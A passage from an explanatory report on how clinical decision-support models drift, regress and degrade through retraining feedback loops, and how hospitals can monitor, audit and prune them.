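Changing models can turn many correct judgements into wrong ones. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured how often this happened (the regression rate) in models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search, which isn't a medical task. The rate was 22.6% when moving from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0. When moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, it was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another, so a prompt that suits the old model may not suit the new one.

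Returning to the old model also carries risk. In the same study, upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, but switching back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. A hospital that restores the old version after a failed test should rerun the whole test set, especially if staff have rewritten the prompt in the meantime.

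## Whether correction loops keep decision support accurate over the years

A release test can establish that the software's advice is right on the day it goes live. Hospitals then rely on a correction loop to keep it right, repeatedly collecting clinicians' corrections, changing the software and testing it. To find out whether this works, researchers could randomly assign half of forty hospitals with the same software to run the full loop and the other half to repair only dangerous faults. Every year for at least five years, experts who hadn't seen the software's advice would diagnose a random sample of patients from each hospital. The researchers would then compare how often the software was wrong in the two groups, and how many patients died, went undiagnosed or had unnecessary tests.

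Nobody seems to have published a study of whether correction loops keep decision support accurate over the years. The laboratory that added rules for 29 months, described earlier, had no comparison group, and its own pathologists judged whether the comments were right.

### How little researchers have measured

El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases for evidence on how clinical AI performs once its developers have finished building it. They screened 628 records and kept 18. Only a few of these followed a system in live use, mostly in radiology and in rich countries. The others were silent trials, studies of monitoring methods, tests of how well a model copes with new conditions, and studies of how hospitals organise oversight. Trials that compare one way of monitoring with another, or with none, were largely absent. (The reviewers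 left out regulators' and vendors' reports, which may contain some of the missing evidence.)

*Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2026) looked for experiments in which a human expert could alter how a deployed model behaved. Of 3,012 papers, 15 qualified, though some fit that description only loosely. In one, clinicians checked the model while its developers were still building it. Another tested its method on synthetic data and a research dataset about kidney cancer. The review found a lack of rigorous, prospective evaluation in real clinics. It proposes letting clinicians adjust a model's inputs, outputs or cut-offs without retraining it, which would keep both good and bad corrections out of the model's weights.

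*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), published in November, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None of the studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight, although nearly all the projects had involved doctors before launch. Yesil doesn't name the review, its authors or its journal, so readers can't check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as formal. The title overstates the finding, since a hospital may have oversight that a published study doesn't mention. Some services do continue oversight after launch. El Arab and colleagues include one for skin lesions, in which consultants gave second readings and staff investigated the causes of missed cases. Until someone identifies the review Yesil describes, it is weak evidence, though it fits the general scarcity of published work on oversight.

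Evidence on patient outcomes is even scarcer. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* covers 50 studies, of which 12 involved live use and eight reported clinical outcomes, a category that included diagnostic accuracy. Only 34 of the devices counted in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* were linked to a registered prospective trial.

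### Drift in a sepsis alert

The evidence that decision support can go wrong over time is much stronger. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the largest American supplier of hospital record systems, repeatedly scores inpatients' risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the score is high. Wong and colleagues (2021) compared its scores at 24 US hospitals before and during the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of patients whose scores were high enough for an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) mentions that one hospital switched off its sepsis alerts for a time.

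Some of the extra alerts may have been right, because the patients who remained in hospital were sicker. The model also had problems before the pandemic. In a separate study of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019, Wong and colleagues found that its area under the curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the cut-off the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. A hospital that noticed only the jump in alerts in 2020 and adjusted the cut-off to bring them back to normal would have returned the model to its earlier poor performance.

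Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the case to examine how no one can end up responsible for monitoring and correcting clinical AI.

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* comes closest to testing, with and without a loop, whether regular retraining prevents this kind of decline. The researchers trained a model on 2016 and 2017 data to predict, from emergency triage, which patients would need admission, then ran it on data from 2018 to 2023, once unchanged and twice with regular retraining.

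| Version | Area under the curve | Predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 0.875 | 83.0% |
| Retrained every six months | 0.893 | 85.9% |
| Retrained every three months | 0.892 | 85.7% |

Retraining helped a little, and doing it twice as often gave no further improvement. The unchanged model got worse mainly between 2020 and 2022. Its forecast of the number of beds needed went from almost exactly right to wrong by about seven beds a day, because its predicted risks no longer added up to the right total. A hospital that tracked only the area under the curve would have missed this, since the model still ranked patients well and scored slightly above the 0.860 it had reached on the training data.

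These results probably overstate the benefit of retraining. The model ran only on old records, so its predictions couldn't change how patients were treated or affect the outcomes it was later trained on.

Drift in accuracy isn't inevitable. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, from several fields, lost accuracy over time, but warns against applying that percentage to pathology software. One tool that El Arab and colleagues describe, which predicts blood culture results, stayed accurate as the patients and the clinical setting changed.

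### How a hospital can notice drift

Alert counts, expert audits and patient outcomes each reveal something different.

| Method | Usual delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often each alert appears | Days or weeks | Alerts that go to the wrong patients at the usual rate |
| Have experts check a random sample of cases | Weeks | Rare errors, and errors in small groups of patients |
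| Compare predictions with what happened to patients | Days to years | Errors hidden by treatment |

Alerts are easy to count, but the count can't establish whether they were right. In the sepsis case, sicker patients, a worse model or both would have produced the same rise in alerts.

An audit can show whether decision support stays accurate, but a small sample will often miss rare errors. The skin-lesion service therefore also tracked patients who came back with the same problem. This finds missed cases more efficiently, but only if the patients return to the same service.

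Outcome checks come closest to what matters, but for slow diseases they come late, as the three-year wait in the breast-screening study showed.

Overall figures can also hide a local fault. El Arab and colleagues describe software for detecting brain haemorrhages whose false alarms varied with the make of scanner. The average could stay steady while one scanner's results got worse, so it helps to break down the figures by scanner, laboratory and patient group. Other studies in their review traced harmful changes to new laboratory assays and to shifts in patients' ages.

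*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* lists how much change should prompt action as an open research question. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stopping thresholds in advance, then looking for the cause of a change before retraining the model. Looking for the cause first is sensible. If a laboratory has started reporting a test in different units, for example, a programmer should convert the units, since retraining would only adapt the model to the mistake.

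### A model that learns from its own success

Outcome checks have a deeper problem when doctors act on the predictions, because treatment changes the outcomes being checked. In a hypothetical example, a model flags 100 patients, each with a 40% risk of deteriorating. Without treatment, 40 would deteriorate. Their doctors treat all 100, which prevents 30 of those cases, so only 10 patients deteriorate.

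Someone who now compares the predictions with the outcomes will conclude that the model overestimates risk fourfold. If the developer retrains the model on these outcomes, it will assign such patients a 10% risk. Suppose it flags only patients with a risk above 20%. The next 100 such patients will get no flag, and if their doctors depend on the model to notice them, 40 will deteriorate. Retraining on the new outcomes would restore the 40% estimate and the flags. With yearly retraining, the number of patients who deteriorate would alternate between 10 and 40 per 100, whereas it would have stayed at 10 if the developer had left the model alone.

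(Mixing in older data delays the failure without preventing it. With one year of data from before the launch, the model learns a risk of 25% after one year of use and 20% after two, at which point the flags stop.)

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the underestimated risk and the swings, which it calls oscillation. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* had already warned in 2022 that developers might end up "updating away useful signals".

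The reverse can happen when a prediction leads doctors to withhold treatment. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical example about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After several years of this, retraining lowers the estimate for such patients to zero. Meanwhile ECMO may have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital can't learn that from its own data because none of them received it.

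Only simulations show how large the effect might be in practice. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, used records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two American health systems to simulate doctors who followed a model's warnings to varying degrees and gave treatments of varying effectiveness. In each simulation, they set the cut-off so that the model still flagged 90% of the patients it was meant to flag.

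- A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining, so it raised more false alarms.
- A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% if its developers built it after the hospital had begun using a model for kidney injury.
- When the hospital used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

The losses in the second and third cases occur because treating a patient's kidneys also changes their chance of dying. A hospital can therefore spoil one model's training data by installing another model, even if it never retrains the first.

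In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid said that "we live in a model-eat-model world" in which a carelessly deployed model can eventually make itself useless. The simulation doesn't quite show this, because it covered only one round of retraining and one kind of model, and nobody knows how closely real doctors would behave like the simulated ones.

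A simulation from this year, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, kept the model fixed and varied only how often doctors acted on it and how well their treatment worked. The model's measured accuracy fell significantly as both approached 100%. A hospital that relied on measured accuracy alone might therefore retrain or abandon a tool whose accuracy appeared to fall because doctors were acting on it and treating patients successfully.

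Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that a repeatedly retrained model can settle down if it is suitably constrained and part of what it predicts doesn't depend on the model at all. Patients' underlying illness is presumably such a part. But the proof concerns the direction in which the model settles, so a hospital's model might keep ranking patients sensibly while still giving them risks that are too low.

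### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy, which Vaid and colleagues recommend, is to record which patients had a prediction, whether the doctor saw it and what the doctor did next. Most other remedies depend on this record. It also helps people interpret a fall in accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that if doctors followed nearly all the warnings and fewer patients deteriorated than predicted, the poor figures may be a sign of success.

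With such a record, a developer might leave the treated patients out of the training data. That would introduce a different error, because flagged patients whom doctors chose not to treat are unusual. The doctors may have thought these patients were obviously well, or too ill to benefit from treatment.

A better approach is to estimate two risks for each patient, one with treatment and one without. The model in the illustration would give 10% with treatment and 40% without, and the 40% would keep triggering the flag. To learn both risks, the model needs data on similar patients who did and didn't get the treatment, ideally from a randomised trial. If the data come from ordinary records, the developer has to assume that the records contain everything important that influenced the doctors' choices, which is rarely true.

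Hospitals can also test for the effect directly. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random and checking whether the outcomes differ. They estimate the minimum number of people needed in each group as

N = 3.84 × (2(a + b) − (a + b)²) / (2(a − b)²),

where a and b are the shares of people in the two groups who have the outcome. Applied to the flagged patients in the illustration, with the flag hidden for a random half, a is 0.4 and b is 0.1, and N is 16. With groups that small, about half of such tests would miss the effect. A hospital would need about 33 in each group to have a four-in-five chance of finding it, and around ten people would deteriorate because nobody saw their flags. Few ethics committees would allow that. For a weaker effect, such as 12% against 10%, the formula gives about 1,900 patients in each group.

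Randomising whole wards or hospitals is easier to justify while nobody knows whether a model helps, since those without it continue ordinary care. But these trials are expensive and can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date.

Retraining less may be the best policy for many hospitals. One study included by El Arab and colleagues found that monitoring could avoid harmful retraining if it accounted for the effect of treatment. A manufacturer with an FDA plan that authorises retraining could build the same check into its tests.

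### Clinicians who have seen the answer

Retraining can also reinforce a diagnostic model's mistakes, because the "outcome" in its training data is often a diagnosis that a doctor wrote after seeing the model's answer. If the doctor accepted a false alarm, it enters the training data as a confirmed case. Gower-Winter and Krempl cite work by Adam and colleagues in which such over-reliance raised a model's false-positive rate after retraining.

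The experiment with misleading mammogram suggestions showed that doctors do accept wrong answers. El Arab and colleagues reviewed studies with more recent evidence. In one from 2026, a language model helped doctors read brain scans faster and more accurately on average, but also led them to change some right answers to wrong ones. Another, of a system in live use, documented a case in which a clinician had probably deferred to the software's error.

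Relying on AI for a long time may also weaken the skill that doctors need to correct it. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for spotting growths in the bowel, looking only at examinations done without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed, so the AI may not have caused all of the fall. The study didn't test whether the doctors had become worse at noticing the AI's errors, but it would be surprising if they hadn't, since a doctor who overlooks a growth can't point out that the software missed it too.

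Endoscopists worry about becoming dependent on AI, according to a survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*. The review says that meaningful oversight requires, among other things, that clinicians can continue working safely when the system is unavailable. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement.

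All this makes the number of corrections a treacherous measure. In this invented example, the software gets worse while clinicians get less likely to notice:

| Each month | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the software | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong answers | 200 | 400 |
| Share that clinicians correct | 60% | 30% |
| Corrections received | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong answers left uncorrected | 80 | 280 |

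The committee receives 120 corrections a month throughout and may well conclude that nothing has changed.

A blind audit would reveal that clinicians are catching a smaller share of the software's errors. Experts diagnose a random sample of cases without seeing the software's answer or the original doctor's, and someone then compares the three. In a sample of 1,000 cases, they should find about 20 wrong answers from the software in the first year and 40 in the third. Clinicians would already have corrected about 12 each time, so their detection rate would have fallen from about 60% to 30%, which the hospital can't work out from the corrections alone.

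The audit's diagnoses also make better training data, because the software hasn't influenced them. But at five minutes a case, an expert needs 83 hours to audit 1,000 cases, and somebody has to settle the cases where the expert may be wrong. A hospital could reduce the work by auditing the most dangerous conditions more heavily. If clinicians take turns as auditors, they get regular practice at working unaided, which may slow any loss of skill.

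### Sound corrections that add up to a bad system

A protocol can get worse as corrections accumulate, even if every correction is right. Suppose a hospital misses a clot in the lungs and adds a rule that tells doctors to order a CT scan with contrast dye for certain breathless patients. A year later, another patient's kidneys fail after a scan, and the hospital adds a rule against contrast dye for people with very poor kidney function. Both rules are reasonable, but they conflict for a patient who fits both, and the protocol has no guidance on which risk matters more. The conflict would be harder to notice in a language model's prompt, because the model might follow one rule for one patient and the other for the next.

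Reviewers who consider one proposal at a time will easily miss such conflicts. Vanderbilt University Medical Center had 419 alerts in use when it began its Clickbusters clean-up programme. Those alerts form 87,571 possible pairs (419 × 418 / 2). Most pairs could never apply to the same patient, but nobody can check the rest from memory. Software can at least list the pairs whose conditions overlap and whose advice differs, and test them on stored cases that meet both sets of conditions.

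Clickbusters, a programme that McCoy and colleagues described in 2022, dealt mainly with the burden of alerts. Volunteer clinicians each took on some alerts, reviewed them in ten steps, and competed for prizes. They could propose repairing, narrowing or retiring an alert. In two three-month rounds, they reviewed 84 of the 419 alerts, and the number of times alerts fired each week fell by more than 70,000 from about 488,000, or 15%. This is a good result for six months' work, but the programme didn't establish whether patients did better or worse.

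In a programme called "Getting Rid of Stupid Stuff", Hawaii Pacific Health asked its staff which parts of the electronic record were pointless. Ashton reported in 2018 that one task, in which nurses clicked to confirm their hourly rounds, had taken about 1,700 nursing hours a month at four hospitals. The hospitals removed it. That task was record-keeping, but old decision-support alerts stay in place for the same reasons. The person who asked for an alert has usually moved on, and nobody wants to be responsible if something goes wrong after its removal.

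That fear has some basis. Catheter infections rose after the Singapore hospitals dropped their reminder, although the rise may have been chance. An old alert may also look useless because it works. Doctors who now order a test before the reminder appears may have learned the habit from the reminder, and new doctors won't have learned it. A hospital can check whether an alert is still needed by retiring it on a few randomly chosen wards and counting how often patients there still get the test. If the rate holds for several months, including a change of junior doctors, the hospital can retire the alert everywhere and keep the old rule on file in case it is needed again.
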